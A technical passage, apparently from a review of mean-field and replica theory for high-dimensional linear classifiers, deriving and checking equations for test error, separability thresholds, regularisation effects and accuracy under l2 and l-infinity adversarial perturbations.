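q = ⟨(m̂²κ³θ² + q̂κ²)/(λ + V̂κ)²⟩,

where the angle brackets average over the d directions. If every κ is 1, the earlier equations return. In directions with small κ, λ dominates the denominator, so regularisation suppresses them most. For the block feature model, the averages become sums over the blocks with κ = ψ and θ² = t, each weighted by the block's share of the inputs. Label noise changes only the average over y, which is now the sign of s⋆ + τξ. Tanner and colleagues include both features, and adversarial training adds one more parameter and its conjugate to their system.

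For the balanced Gaussian mixture x = yμ + z with standard Gaussian noise and |μ| = r, the score is ω = ym + √q z. Then m̂ = α E[yf], the other two equations for the examples stay the same, and r² replaces ρ in the equations for the weights. In the limit of large λ, where training reduces to the averaging rule, every example with label y exerts the same pull, f = ya, with a constant a. That gives m̂ = αa and q̂ = αa², and hence

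m/√q = r²/√(r² + 1/α),

which is the formula derived by hand for the averaging rule. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues give the general version for several classes with different covariances, where m, q and V become a set of vectors and matrices for each class.

### A check in closed form

With the square loss one can solve the equations on paper and compare the result with ordinary regression theory. Take ρ = 1, no regularisation and α above 1, and write c = √(2/π), the average of |s⋆|. The pull is f = (y − ω)/(1 + V), so

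V̂ = α/(1 + V), m̂ = αc/(1 + V), q̂ = α(1 + q − 2cm)/(1 + V)².

With λ = 0, the first equation for the weights becomes V = 1/V̂ = (1 + V)/α, which gives V = 1/(α − 1). Then V̂ = α − 1 and m̂ = c(α − 1), so m = m̂/V̂ = c. Substituting these values into the equation for q leaves q = c² + (1 + q − 2c²)/α, and therefore

q = c² + (1 − c²)/(α − 1).

The cosine between student and teacher is c/√(c² + (1 − c²)/(α − 1)). This gives the following errors:

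| | α = 1.1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.386 | 0.798 | 0.935 |
| clean error | 37.4% | 20.6% | 11.5% |

Regression theory gives the same answer without replicas. The best linear prediction of the label from the teacher's score is cs⋆, which leaves a residual with variance 1 − c². The input components perpendicular to the teacher are independent of the label, so the residual is pure noise in those directions. The resulting error in the least-squares weights has squared length, divided by d, equal to (1 − c²)/(α − 1) in the limit. The weights' component along the teacher's direction is c, so q = c² + (1 − c²)/(α − 1).

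The training loss also agrees. At the solution, the stationary function equals (α − 1)(1 − c²)/2. Multiplying this by 2d gives (n − d)(1 − c²), the textbook value for the sum of squared residuals after fitting d coefficients to n observations.

For large α, the cosine formula gives an error of 0.2405/√α, the rate that Aubin and colleagues derived for this loss. Noiseless labels don't help least squares, because a linear function cannot match labels that are always +1 or −1. The residual acts as noise with variance 0.36.

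### Why convexity makes replica symmetry safe

Replica symmetry assumes that two weight vectors drawn from the Gibbs measure almost always have the same overlap. If L is convex and λ > 0, the measure has a single peak. The term λ‖w‖²/2 limits its width, so the variance in any direction is at most 1/(βλ). Two draws therefore get closer as β grows, and V is at most 1/λ. The equations satisfy this bound because V = 1/(λ + V̂) and V̂ is nonnegative for a convex loss.

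Physicists also have a standard stability test for the symmetric solution, due to de Almeida and Thouless. In the present model it requires

α E[(1 − P′)²] < 1,

where P′ is the derivative of P with respect to ω. A short calculation shows that convex losses always pass. For them P′ lies between 0 and 1, so (1 − P′)² is at most 1 − P′. Since 1 − P′ = −V ∂f/∂ω, the average α E[1 − P′] equals VV̂ = V̂/(λ + V̂), which is below 1 whenever λ is positive. For unregularised least squares the left side of the test is 1/α. It reaches 1 exactly at α = 1, the position of the interpolation peak.

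The test can fail when the loss is not convex. An example is the loss that counts errors, which is 1 when ys is negative and 0 otherwise. With y = +1, the proximal operator P moves a score ω between −√(2V) and 0 up to zero, because the penalty for the move is smaller than the loss it removes. A score slightly below −√(2V) stays where it is. P therefore jumps at −√(2V), the average of (1 − P′)² is infinite, and the test fails whenever some examples have scores on both sides of the jump.

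If the test fails, the low-loss weight vectors no longer form one group. Two copies may sit in the same valley of the loss or in different ones, so a single q cannot describe their overlap. The symmetric equations may still have a solution that looks reasonable, but it can give the wrong value for the minimum training loss. More elaborate guesses allow a distribution of overlaps. Even a correct calculation of the global minimum then has limited practical value, because gradient descent may stop in another valley with a different test error.

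### Routes to a proof

Mathematicians have derived the same equations in at least three other ways. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and concludes that they lead to essentially the same system for Gaussian inputs. The methods differ mainly in which models they provide a proof for.

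Aubin and colleagues use the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, which rests on an inequality by Gordon. They first rotate the coordinates so that one axis points along the teacher. The labels depend only on the inputs along this axis. The remaining inputs form a Gaussian matrix B that is independent of the labels. Next they write each loss as a maximum over an auxiliary variable, so that B appears only in a product u·Bv, where u collects the auxiliary variables and v the weights perpendicular to the teacher. Gordon's inequality allows them to study a simpler problem with

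‖u‖ (h·v) + ‖v‖ (g·u)

in place of u·Bv, where h and g are two independent Gaussian vectors. If the minimum of the simpler problem is close to some constant with high probability, then so is that of the original one: the probability of a given deviation is at most twice as large. In the simpler problem the directions of u and v are easy to optimise, which leaves only three variables:

min over m and q, max over V, of λq/2 − (q − m²/ρ)/(2V) + α E[M(y, ω)].

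Eliminating the hatted parameters from the replica result gives exactly this function. The derivation here uses no copies and no symmetry assumption, so it confirms the replica equations, but it requires Gaussian inputs and a convex loss.

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues extend the argument to general covariances and bound the error at finite size. For suitable averages over the trained weights, the probability that an average differs from its predicted value by more than ε is at most (C/ε²)e^(−cnε⁴), where C and c don't depend on n. The guaranteed error therefore shrinks like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many examples. The bound is probably loose, since typical fluctuations of such averages shrink like n^(−1/2).

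Approximate message passing starts from an algorithm instead. For the present model, it repeats three steps:

ωᵢ ← w·xᵢ/√d − V fᵢ,

fᵢ ← f(yᵢ, ωᵢ),

w ← (V̂w + Σ fᵢxᵢ/√d)/(λ + V̂).

The first step subtracts the effect that example i has had on its own score. This correction keeps the ωᵢ Gaussian from one round to the next and lets a recursion for a few numbers, the state evolution, track the algorithm exactly in the limit. The fixed points of this recursion satisfy the six equations. When the algorithm stops changing, the last line reduces to λw = Σ fᵢxᵢ/√d, with fᵢ = −ℓ′(yᵢ, sᵢ), which is the condition that the gradient of L is zero. A proof still has to show that the algorithm converges to such a point. Aubin and colleagues chose the min-max theorem because they did not know how to prove this directly.

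Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues used message passing for Gaussian mixtures because the min-max argument had not yet been adapted to their problem. With several classes, the trained weights form a matrix whose rows cannot be treated separately, and when the classes have different covariances, this matrix is correlated with each class in a different way. They have to assume that the solution is unique, whereas Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues prove uniqueness as part of their teacher-student theorem.

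The third route, leave-one-out analysis, compares the classifier trained on all examples with the one trained on all but example i. It is a rigorous relative of Mézard's argument about adding one pattern. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L without that example. Adding the example shifts the weights by about H⁻¹xᵢfᵢ/√d and hence its own score by fᵢ · xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ/d. For large d, the last factor is nearly the same for every example, and

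V = tr(H⁻¹)/d.

Random matrix theory gives the value of this trace. For unregularised least squares, H is the sum of xᵢxᵢᵀ/d over i, and the known average of its inverse gives V = d/(n − d − 1), which tends to the 1/(α − 1) found above. The trace formula can also be used to measure V on a real trained classifier. The argument applies only to losses with a second derivative, so the hinge loss must be replaced by a smooth approximation.

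According to Yaakoubi and colleagues, all three routes usually either require Gaussian inputs or rely on an argument that other inputs behave like Gaussian ones. Their extension to non-Gaussian inputs builds on a conjectured version of the min-max theorem.

### Solving the equations numerically

For most losses the equations have no closed solution, but a computer solves them in well under a second. The averages over y and ω reduce to one-dimensional integrals. Since the loss depends only on ys, examples with label −1 are mirror images of those with label +1, and it is enough to treat y = +1 and double the result. Write f(ω) for the pull at y = +1, N(x; v) for the Gaussian density with mean zero and variance v, and σ² = ρ − m²/q for the variance of the teacher's score when ω is known. Then

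V̂ = −2α ∫ N(ω; q) Φ(mω/(qσ)) f′(ω) dω,

q̂ = 2α ∫ N(ω; q) Φ(mω/(qσ)) f(ω)² dω,

m̂ = 2α ∫ N(ω; q) N(mω/q; σ²) f(ω) dω.

With label noise, σ² becomes ρ + τ² − m²/q, and nothing else changes.

The iteration starts from rough values such as m = 0, q = 1 and V = 1. Each step computes P and f on a grid of ω, evaluates the three integrals, and inserts the results into the equations for V, m and q. Replacing the old values completely can make the iteration oscillate. Damping prevents this by mixing the old and new values, for example half of each. The iteration stops when the relative changes fall below a threshold such as 10⁻⁸. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues have published code that does this for general covariances.

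The square loss with ρ = 1, α = 2 and λ = 1 serves as a test case. The predicted clean error after successive rounds, from the starting values above and without damping, is 28.6%, 21.1%, 19.2%, 18.9% and 18.8%. The exact solution has V = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414, m ≈ 0.467 and q ≈ 0.316. Code that reproduces these numbers and the three errors for the unregularised case probably has the right factors and signs.

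For the hinge loss, the pull has kinks at ω = 1 − V and ω = 1. Standard quadrature rules lose accuracy there, so it is best to split the integrals at these points. For this loss, V̂ is α/V times the probability that yω lies between 1 − V and 1. This probability is the share of training examples that end up exactly on the margin. The general set of six equations in Aubin and colleagues' paper has a misprint. The last argument of the function f should be Σ, their symbol for V, instead of the conjugate Σ̂. Their shorter set of three equations is correct.

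Three results can indicate a failed calculation. A negative σ² would require the overlap m to exceed √(ρq), which is impossible because m/√(ρq) is a cosine, so it means that the last step was too large or the integrals are inaccurate. V̂ can't be negative for a convex loss, so a negative value suggests a sign error or the wrong branch of the proximal operator. If two starting points lead to different solutions, either there is a mistake in the calculation or the loss isn't convex.

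Other symptoms, such as slow convergence and divergence, come from the training problem itself. For least squares without regularisation, each round replaces V by (1 + V)/α. At α = 2, the distance to the solution halves each round. At α = 1.1, it shrinks by only 9% per round, so reducing it a thousandfold takes 73 rounds instead of 10. Below α = 1, there are fewer examples than dimensions, so some changes to the weights leave every training score the same and V grows without limit. A small positive λ restores a solution, with V ≈ (1 − α)/λ. As λ goes to zero, V diverges but m and q stay finite, and at α = 0.5 the clean error tends to 33.9%.

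Unregularised logistic training on noiseless teacher labels fails in another way. Some weight vector separates the classes perfectly, and scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no minimiser exists. When the equations are iterated, q keeps growing while m/√(ρq) converges. Solving them for positive values of λ that decrease towards zero gives the limiting error, which equals the max-margin classifier's error.

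## Predicting accuracy on clean inputs

The self-consistent equations give m and q. Turning these into an error rate takes one more step, which differs between the two data models.

### From order parameters to error rates

In the teacher-student model with label noise, the label is the sign of u = s⋆ + τξ. The noise ξ is independent of both the input and the training set, so u has variance ρ + τ² and its covariance with the student's score s is still m. The classifier makes a mistake when u and s have opposite signs. The wedge argument for noiseless labels still applies, with the correlation between u and s as the cosine of the angle θ, and gives

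clean error = θ/π = (1/π) arccos( m/√((ρ + τ²)q) ).

If ρ = 1 and the student's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the teacher's, noise with τ = 0.5 raises the error from 14.4% to 20.2%.

With noisy labels, the error and the rate at which it falls with α depend on whether predictions are compared with the noisy labels or with the teacher's noiseless ones. For τ = 0.5, unregularised least squares has an error of 17.7% on the noisy labels at α = 10 and 15.1% at α = 100. Its excess over the minimum of 14.8% falls from 2.9 to 0.3 points, in proportion to 1/α. The error on the noiseless labels falls from 10.1% to 3.1%, in proportion to 1/√α. The rates differ because the noiseless error is proportional to the angle between student and teacher, whereas the excess noisy error is proportional to the square of that angle when the angle is small.

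For the balanced Gaussian mixture, ys is Gaussian with mean m and variance q, so

clean error = Φ(−m/√q).

The ratio m/√q equals r times the cosine between w and μ. Misalignment increases the error much less here than in the teacher-student model. For r = 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives an error of 3.6%, compared with 2.3% for perfect alignment.

When the classes differ in size, the classifier needs a bias b, a constant that it adds to the score. If a fraction p of the inputs belongs to class +1, the error that Mignacco and colleagues derive becomes, in the present notation,

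clean error = p Φ(−(m + b)/√q) + (1 − p) Φ(−(m − b)/√q).

Each term is the contribution of one class, and the two can differ greatly. For r = 1, α = 2 and p = 0.2, the lowest error any method can reach is 14.1%. The classifier that reaches it mislabels 4.8% of the large class and 51% of the small one.

### How fast the error falls with more data

The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest expected error given the training set and the random model. With a noiseless teacher, the training set rules out every weight vector that misclassifies any of its examples. In the proportional limit, the Bayes-optimal classifier uses the average of the remaining vectors, while the Gibbs rule picks one of them at random.

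Take ρ = 1, and let q_B be the overlap between two of the remaining vectors. The teacher is statistically just another of these vectors, so the Gibbs student's cosine with the teacher is also q_B. The average vector has overlap q_B with the teacher too, but its squared norm is only q_B, which makes its cosine √q_B. Therefore

Bayes error = (1/π) arccos √q_B, Gibbs error = (1/π) arccos q_B.

At α ≈ 1.04, for example, q_B is 0.5, so the Bayes error is 25% and the Gibbs error is 33%. As q_B approaches 1, the ratio of the Gibbs error to the Bayes error approaches √2.

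For large α, the equation for q_B that Aubin and colleagues use implies that the Bayes error approaches 1/(√(2π) I α), where I is the average of φ(z)/Φ(z) over a standard Gaussian z with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. Since I ≈ 0.9032, the coefficient of 1/α agrees with their constant of 0.4417. Multiplying it by √2 gives the constant for the Gibbs rule.

| Training rule | Error for large α, noiseless teacher |
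|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.442/α |
| max-margin | 0.500/α |
| Gibbs | 0.625/α |
| least squares | 0.241/√α |

The max-margin classifier needs about 13% more examples than the Bayes-optimal classifier to reach the same error, and the Gibbs rule needs 41% more. Logistic training with the best λ does better than either. Aubin and colleagues found that its error exceeds the Bayes error by about 10⁻⁵. The best λ shrinks towards zero as α grows, and if λ is kept fixed, the error no longer falls at the optimal rate. They also constructed a non-convex loss and a matching regularisation that reach the Bayes error exactly, but constructing them requires knowing how the teacher generates the labels. The near-optimal result for ordinary logistic regression depends on the labelling rule being linear. It performed very poorly on data from a teacher that no single-layer classifier can match.

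### When the training data are separable

A training set is linearly separable if some weight vector classifies every example correctly. Separability determines how the logistic and hinge losses behave at small λ, and it has a sharp threshold in the proportional limit.

Consider all weight vectors with q = 1 whose cosine with the teacher, or with μ in the mixture, is R. Let t = ys be the signed score that such a vector gives to a fresh example. The min-max argument shows that some vector in this group gives every training example a signed score of at least κ if

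α E[max(0, κ − t)²] < 1 − R².

The left side measures how far typical examples fall short of κ. The right side measures how much the weights can vary perpendicular to the teacher to fit individual examples. The data are separable if the condition holds at κ = 0 for some R.

In the balanced mixture, t = rR + g with a standard Gaussian g. The threshold is then

α* = max over R of (1 − R²)/E[max(0, g − rR)²],

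which agrees with the formula that Mignacco and colleagues prove.

| Class separation r | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold α* | 2 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 20.7 |

At r = 0, the labels are random, with both classes equally likely, and the threshold is the classical value of 2. Unequal class sizes make separation easier because the bias alone classifies most examples correctly. For random labels split 80 to 20, the threshold is 2.67.

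A noiseless teacher separates the data at every α. With label noise and ρ = 1, the condition reduces to

α* = max over R of π(1 − R²)/(θ − sin θ cos θ), with cos θ = R/√(1 + τ²).

This is about 4.1 at τ = 0.5 and 36 at τ = 0.05. When the noise is small, it is close to 1.81/τ, so a data set with a few wrong labels can remain separable even with many examples per dimension.

In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied inputs from several Gaussian clusters with labels from a teacher. If the clusters share one covariance and the teacher's direction is uncorrelated with their centres, the threshold is the same as for one Gaussian cloud. Solving the self-consistent equations for small λ is another way to locate a threshold, and it requires no formula for the threshold. Mignacco and colleagues point out that the quantity called V here diverges at the transition.

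The same condition gives the margin of the max-margin classifier, which is the largest κ for which some R satisfies the condition. That R is the cosine between the classifier and the teacher. For a noiseless teacher and large α, the margin is about 1.004/α and the error about 0.5005/α, which confirms the constant in the table above. Classical guarantees based on the margin fail in this setting. When Aubin and colleagues inserted the predicted margin into such a guarantee, the resulting error bound grew like √α, while the true error fell like 1/α.

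Montanari, Ruan, Sohn and Yan (first released in 2019, published in a journal in 2025) analyze the max-margin classifier in more depth. They allow Gaussian inputs with a general covariance and labels that depend, possibly with noise, on one weighted sum of the inputs. They use the exact error to derive conditions for benign overfitting, where a classifier fits every noisy training label and still predicts almost as well as possible. They also extend the results to inputs passed through a layer of random, untrained neurons.

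### The error peak and how regularisation removes it

With the square loss, the critical ratio is α = 1 in both data models. There the weights have just enough freedom to fit all n labels exactly, and the one weight vector that does so is enormous. For the balanced mixture without regularisation, the equations can be solved by hand for α above 1:

accuracy = Φ( √(1 − 1/α) · r²/√(r² + 1/α) ).

Without the factor √(1 − 1/α), this formula would give the accuracy of the averaging rule, which is the best possible. The factor therefore accounts for all the accuracy that least squares loses relative to that rule. At r = 1 and α = 2, it raises the error from 20.7% to 28.2%, and at α = 1 the error is 50%.

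A small λ is enough to remove the peak, because it penalises very large weights. Solving the equations for the square loss with a noiseless teacher gives these errors:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ → 0 | 33.9% | 50.0% | 20.6% |
| λ = 0.01 | 33.8% | 33.8% | 20.4% |
| λ = 0.1 | 32.9% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| λ = 0.571 | 32.3% | 25.7% | 18.6% |

At λ = 0.1, doubling the data from α = 0.5 to α = 1 already improves accuracy, as expected. Aubin and colleagues found numerically that the best λ for this loss is 0.5708 at every α. Ordinary regression theory explains this value. As in the closed-form check of the equations, a linear fit leaves 1 − 2/π of the labels' variance as noise. The best ridge penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, (1 − 2/π)/(2/π) = π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.5708.

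The logistic and hinge losses show no peak with a noiseless teacher because the data are always separable. In the mixture, the data do stop being separable, and Mignacco and colleagues observed a kink in the error at α*, which is about 3.7 for r = 1. Increasing λ smoothed the kink away. They note that deep networks trained with the logistic loss show a similar peak.

Above α*, unregularised least squares has a lower error than unregularised logistic regression in the balanced mixture. Mai and Liao had proved that no other unregularised convex loss does better than least squares in this setting. This is surprising because logistic regression is the maximum-likelihood method for this model. The usual optimality of maximum likelihood holds when examples far outnumber weights, which is not the case in the proportional limit. The choice of loss matters less than regularisation, since a well-chosen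 λ gives a lower error than either unregularised method.

Below α*, both losses should give the max-margin classifier as λ goes to zero, but the logistic loss approaches it very slowly. In Mignacco and colleagues' calculation at α = 2, the logistic classifier's error had not converged even at λ = 10⁻¹⁰. Software that uses a seemingly negligible λ may therefore produce a classifier noticeably different from the max-margin one.

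### When strong regularisation is optimal

In the balanced mixture, every increase in λ brings the error closer to the Bayes error, because the trained classifier approaches the averaging rule. Mignacco and colleagues show this for any loss that is smooth around a score of zero.

With unequal classes, the same limit gives poor accuracy because the penalty applies to the weights but not to the bias. As λ grows, the weights shrink to zero while the bias stays at a value that favours the larger class, so the classifier assigns every input to that class. Its error then equals the fraction of inputs in the smaller class. Mignacco and colleagues found this plateau for p as close to one half as 0.49999. The closer p is to one half, the larger λ can be before the error rises to the plateau.

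Correcting the bias afterwards does not remove a second effect. At the minimum, the pulls of all training examples on the bias add up to zero, so each example of the small class pulls harder. For large λ the weights then point along the difference between the two class averages. The averaging rule does better because it uses the exact opposition of the two centres, which makes every example equally informative about μ. The difference of averages is only as accurate as the averaging rule with a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the data, which is 64% at p = 0.2.

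The averaging rule itself still reaches the Bayes error for unequal classes, provided one sets the bias to

b = (q/2m) log(p/(1 − p)).

Mignacco and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with d = 5,000. By contrast, classifiers trained with the square or logistic loss and a freely fitted bias have a test error above the Bayes error at every λ, and their best λ is finite. The remedy in this model is to train with the bias fixed at zero and a very large λ, then choose the bias, which reproduces the averaging rule for any class sizes.

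### Several classes with different covariances

With K classes, the classifier has K weight vectors and K biases. It computes K scores and predicts the class with the highest one. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues proved that for inputs from class k the scores are jointly Gaussian in the limit, with a mean vector and a covariance matrix that depend on k. Then

clean error = 1 − Σ pₖ · P(score k is the highest, given class k),

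where pₖ is the share of class k. For five classes, the means and covariances amount to 100 numbers in place of m and q. With two classes only the difference between the scores matters, and the formula reduces to the earlier one, except that each class has its own q.

"Mean-field theory of single-layer classifiers" applies the theory to two to five equally large classes with random centres and the same spherical noise, using the multi-class version of the logistic loss. The separability threshold falls as the noise grows and rises with the number of classes, because at a given α each of K classes contains only αd/K training examples and is easier to separate from the others. As with two classes, the error approaches the Bayes error as λ grows.

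The best λ becomes finite when the classes have different noise levels, because the averaging rule is no longer optimal. In the earlier example of two equally large classes with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.01, weighting all examples equally estimates each entry of μ with variance 0.055/n, whereas weighting them by inverse noise variance achieves 0.018/n. A finite λ moves the classifier towards the second weighting. With the square loss, an example's influence is its prediction error divided by 1 + V, where V is proportional to the noise variance of its class, so noisier examples have less influence. As λ grows, V goes to zero for both classes and this advantage disappears. The averaging rule also puts the boundary halfway between the centres, although the best boundary is closer to the centre of the less noisy class.

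Yaakoubi and colleagues list three results from 2024 and 2025 that extend the min-max theorem to several classes. They also state equations for non-Gaussian classes, each with its own mean and covariance, but these equations depend on a multi-class version of their unproven min-max conjecture.

### Agreement at finite size

Theory and simulation agree closely for mixtures, as they do for noiseless teachers at d = 1,000 and, in the runs of Vilucchio and colleagues, at d = 500. Mignacco and colleagues report very good agreement for the two-class mixture at negligible λ and at the best λ, mostly at d = 1,000. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues call the agreement excellent for two to five classes, with results averaged over 100 training sets at d = 1,000.

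For least squares, we can estimate the finite-size error by replacing 1/(α − 1) in the formula for q with d/(n − d − 1). At d = 100, this raises the predicted error by less than 0.1 percentage points at α = 2 and by about 0.6 points at α = 1.1, close to the peak, where the error also varies more between training sets. At d = 1,000, both corrections are about ten times smaller. An error of 20% measured on 10,000 test inputs has a standard error of 0.4 points, so away from the peak, sampling noise in the test set often limits the comparison more than finite dimension does.

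Mignacco and colleagues found only one case in which finite size prevents the simulations from agreeing with the theory, which is strong regularisation of a balanced mixture. A random training set almost never has exactly equal classes. With 2,000 examples, the share of class +1 typically differs from one half by about 1.1 percentage points, and at very large λ that is enough to push the classifier to the plateau where it assigns every input to one class. Even their simulations at d = 10,000 reached this plateau, although the theory for exactly equal classes predicts the Bayes error. As d increased, the lowest error moved to larger values of λ, as the theory requires. In practice one therefore has to choose λ by cross-validation, even when the two classes are equally common.

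## Predicting accuracy under attack

The clean-error formulas take the trained weights as fixed and average over fresh inputs. The same approach works when an attacker alters each of these inputs. The attacker here knows the weights, the input and its true label, and may add any perturbation δ whose norm is at most the budget ε.

### The worst perturbation

Adding δ to an input changes its score by w·δ/√d, whatever the input is. The attacker wants to lower the margin ys, the score times the true label, as far as possible. The largest value that w·δ can take when δ has norm 1 is called the dual norm of w, here ‖w‖∗. The worst perturbation therefore lowers the margin by exactly

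D = ε‖w‖∗/√d.

The two usual choices of norm give different attacks. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is largest for a given length of δ when δ is parallel to w, so the worst perturbation is −yεw/‖w‖₂, and the dual norm is again the ℓ2 norm, ‖w‖₂. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest entry, so the attacker can change every entry by up to ε. The worst perturbation moves each entry by the full ε in the direction −y sign(wᵢ), and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. For example, if w = (3, −4), y = −1 and ε = 0.1, the ℓ2 attack is (0.06, −0.08) and changes w·x by 0.5, while the ℓ∞ attack is (0.1, −0.1) and changes it by 0.7.

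One perturbation is thus the worst for all inputs with the same label. The attack succeeds whenever the margin is below D, which gives

adversarial error = P(ys < D), boundary error = P(0 < ys < D).

Deep networks have no such solution. An attacker has to search for a good perturbation and may miss the worst one, so the measured error under attack is only a lower bound on the true error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) point this out for their own experiments in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*.

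### Which budgets to consider

Whether a drop of D is large depends on how widely the scores vary around their class mean. Their standard deviation is √q, with q = wᵀΣw/d for inputs with covariance Σ. Dividing by it gives the attacker's reach,

h = D/√q = ε‖w‖∗/√(wᵀΣw).

The budget has to scale with d so that the reach h stays of order one. If h shrank to zero as d grew, attacks would have no effect in the limit, and if it grew without bound, every input would be vulnerable.

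For ℓ2 attacks and inputs with Σ equal to the identity, the two lengths of w cancel and h = ε. The budget therefore stays of order one in any dimension, even though the length of the inputs grows like √d. For ℓ∞ attacks, h = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all d weights have size 1, then ‖w‖₁ = d and ‖w‖₂ = √d, so the ratio is √d and the budget must be of order 1/√d. For Gaussian weights the ratio is slightly smaller, √(2d/π), so h ≈ 0.80 ε√d.

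Vilucchio and colleagues state the rule for every ℓp norm with p above 1. In the units used here, the budget is proportional to d^(1/2 − 1/p′), where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. Their inputs have variance 1/d, so one has to multiply their budgets by √d to compare them with those here. In their calculations, ℓ2 attacks cause more errors than ℓ∞ attacks at corresponding budgets, because an ℓ∞ perturbation that moves every entry by 1/√d has ℓ2 length 1. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1 could therefore choose the same perturbation, but can usually find a more damaging one.

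When the weights aren't Gaussian, the dual norm becomes one more order parameter, the average of |wᵢ|^p′. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derive self-consistent equations that include it in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. The paper contains two slips. Its assumption about the size of the budget inverts the ratio of powers of d, and a remark after the main theorem swaps which error rises and which falls as the student aligns with the teacher.

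### The averaging rule under attack

In the balanced Gaussian mixture, ys is Gaussian with mean m and variance q. The attack shifts the whole distribution by D, so

accuracy under attack = Φ(m/√q − h).

For the averaging rule with standard Gaussian noise and an ℓ2 attacker, this becomes

Φ( r²/√(r² + 1/α) − ε ).

At r = 2 and α = 1 the first term is 4/√5 ≈ 1.789. Accuracy falls from 96.3% without an attack to 90.1% at a budget of 0.5, 78.5% at a budget of 1, and 50%, or chance, at a budget of 1.789.

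These perturbations are small. At d = 784 a typical input has length 28, so a budget of 1 is 3.6% of that length and changes a typical pixel by 0.036, against noise of size 1. They can lower accuracy so much because almost all of the input's length lies in directions other than w, the only direction that affects the score. Along w, the average input is 1.789 from the decision boundary.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, accuracy also depends on how μ is distributed over the inputs. The examples here use a budget of 1/√d, which is again 0.036 per pixel at d = 784. If μ has Gaussian-like entries across all inputs, the weights also look Gaussian, the reach is 0.80 and accuracy is 83.9%. If all entries of μ have exactly the same size, ‖w‖₁ is larger for the same length, and accuracy is 81.2%. If μ has only one nonzero entry, ‖w‖₁ comes almost entirely from estimation errors in the other weights, and accuracy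 approaches 92.4% as d grows. Clean accuracy is 96.3% in all three cases.

### Random perturbations of the same length

A perturbation of length ε in a random direction has a component of only about ε/√d along w, while the worst perturbation has a component of ε. In the example with d = 784, a random perturbation of length 1 lowers the averaging rule's accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points, compared with almost 18 for the worst ℓ2 perturbation. Random noise would need a length of 57, twice that of the input, to lower the accuracy to 78.5%.

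Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that this factor of √d holds for linear classifiers in general. They compare an input's distance from the decision boundary with the length at which a given small share of random perturbations changes the prediction. For a share of 1%, the ratio in high dimensions should be √d/2.33, or 12.0 at 784 dimensions, because a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 2.33 with probability 1%. They trained a linear support vector machine, which uses the hinge loss, to distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s in the MNIST collection. For images scaled to length 1, the average distance was 0.08 for the worst perturbation and 0.97 for random ones, a ratio of about 12. The agreement is little evidence that images are Gaussian, since the ratio depends only on the random noise, not on how the inputs are distributed.

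*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers classifiers for Gaussian classes that may fail on a small share of the allowed perturbations. For any positive share, however small, the loss of accuracy vanishes as d grows. For r = 2, ε = 1 and d = 784, a classifier built with knowledge of μ reaches about 97.2% if it may fail on 1% of perturbations, close to its clean accuracy of 97.7%, and 84.1% if it has to withstand all of them. The 97.2% figure is the relevant one for random sensor noise, but an attacker who knows the weights will look for the 1% of perturbations on which the classifier fails.

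### The boundary-error integral

In the teacher-student model the margin is no longer Gaussian, because the label depends on the input, and the boundary error requires an integral. Let c = m/√((ρ + τ²)q), the cosine that appears in the clean-error formula, and let φ be the standard Gaussian density. Then

boundary error = ∫₀^h 2φ(t) Φ( tc/√(1 − c²) ) dt.

The variable t = |s|/√q is the absolute value of the student's score divided by the score's standard deviation. The density of t is 2φ(t), with a factor of 2 because the scores s and −s give the same t.

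The second factor is the probability that the prediction is right at a given t. Take a positive score s = t√q. The true label is the sign of u = s⋆ + τξ. Given s, u is Gaussian with mean tm/√q and variance ρ + τ² − m²/q. The prediction is right when u is positive, which has probability Φ(mean/standard deviation) = Φ(tc/√(1 − c²)). On the decision boundary, where t = 0, this is one half, so the student does no better than chance. The probability approaches 1 as t grows, and does so faster for a better-aligned student.

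The upper limit h restricts the integral to inputs close enough to the boundary for the attack to succeed. Tanner and colleagues write the same integral with the complementary error function, using erfc(−a/√2) = 2Φ(a).

For their more general attacks, with the constraint that the sum of δᵢ²/Υᵢ is at most ε², the margin drops by ε√A, where A is the average of Υᵢwᵢ². The reach is then h = ε√(A/q). If the directions in which Σ and the attack act are the same, the solution of the self-consistent equations gives

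A = ⟨Υ(m̂²κ²θ² + q̂κ)/(λ + V̂κ)²⟩,

in the notation of the equations for general covariances. The published formula contains one factor of κ too many. With Υ = 1 it would make A equal to q for any covariance, which contradicts the paper's own definitions of the two quantities. The slip makes no difference when all variances are 1, but it does for the block feature model.

### A worked teacher-student example

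For example, with noiseless labels, standard Gaussian inputs and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, h = 0.5. For a student with a cosine of 0.9, c/√(1 − c²) is 2.065, and five-point numerical integration is accurate enough, giving a boundary error of 26.3%. Adding the clean error of 14.4% gives an adversarial error of about 40.6%.

| Cosine | Clean error | Boundary error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
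| 0 | 50.0% | 19.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 21.3% | 54.6% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 26.3% | 40.6% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 38.3% | 38.3% |

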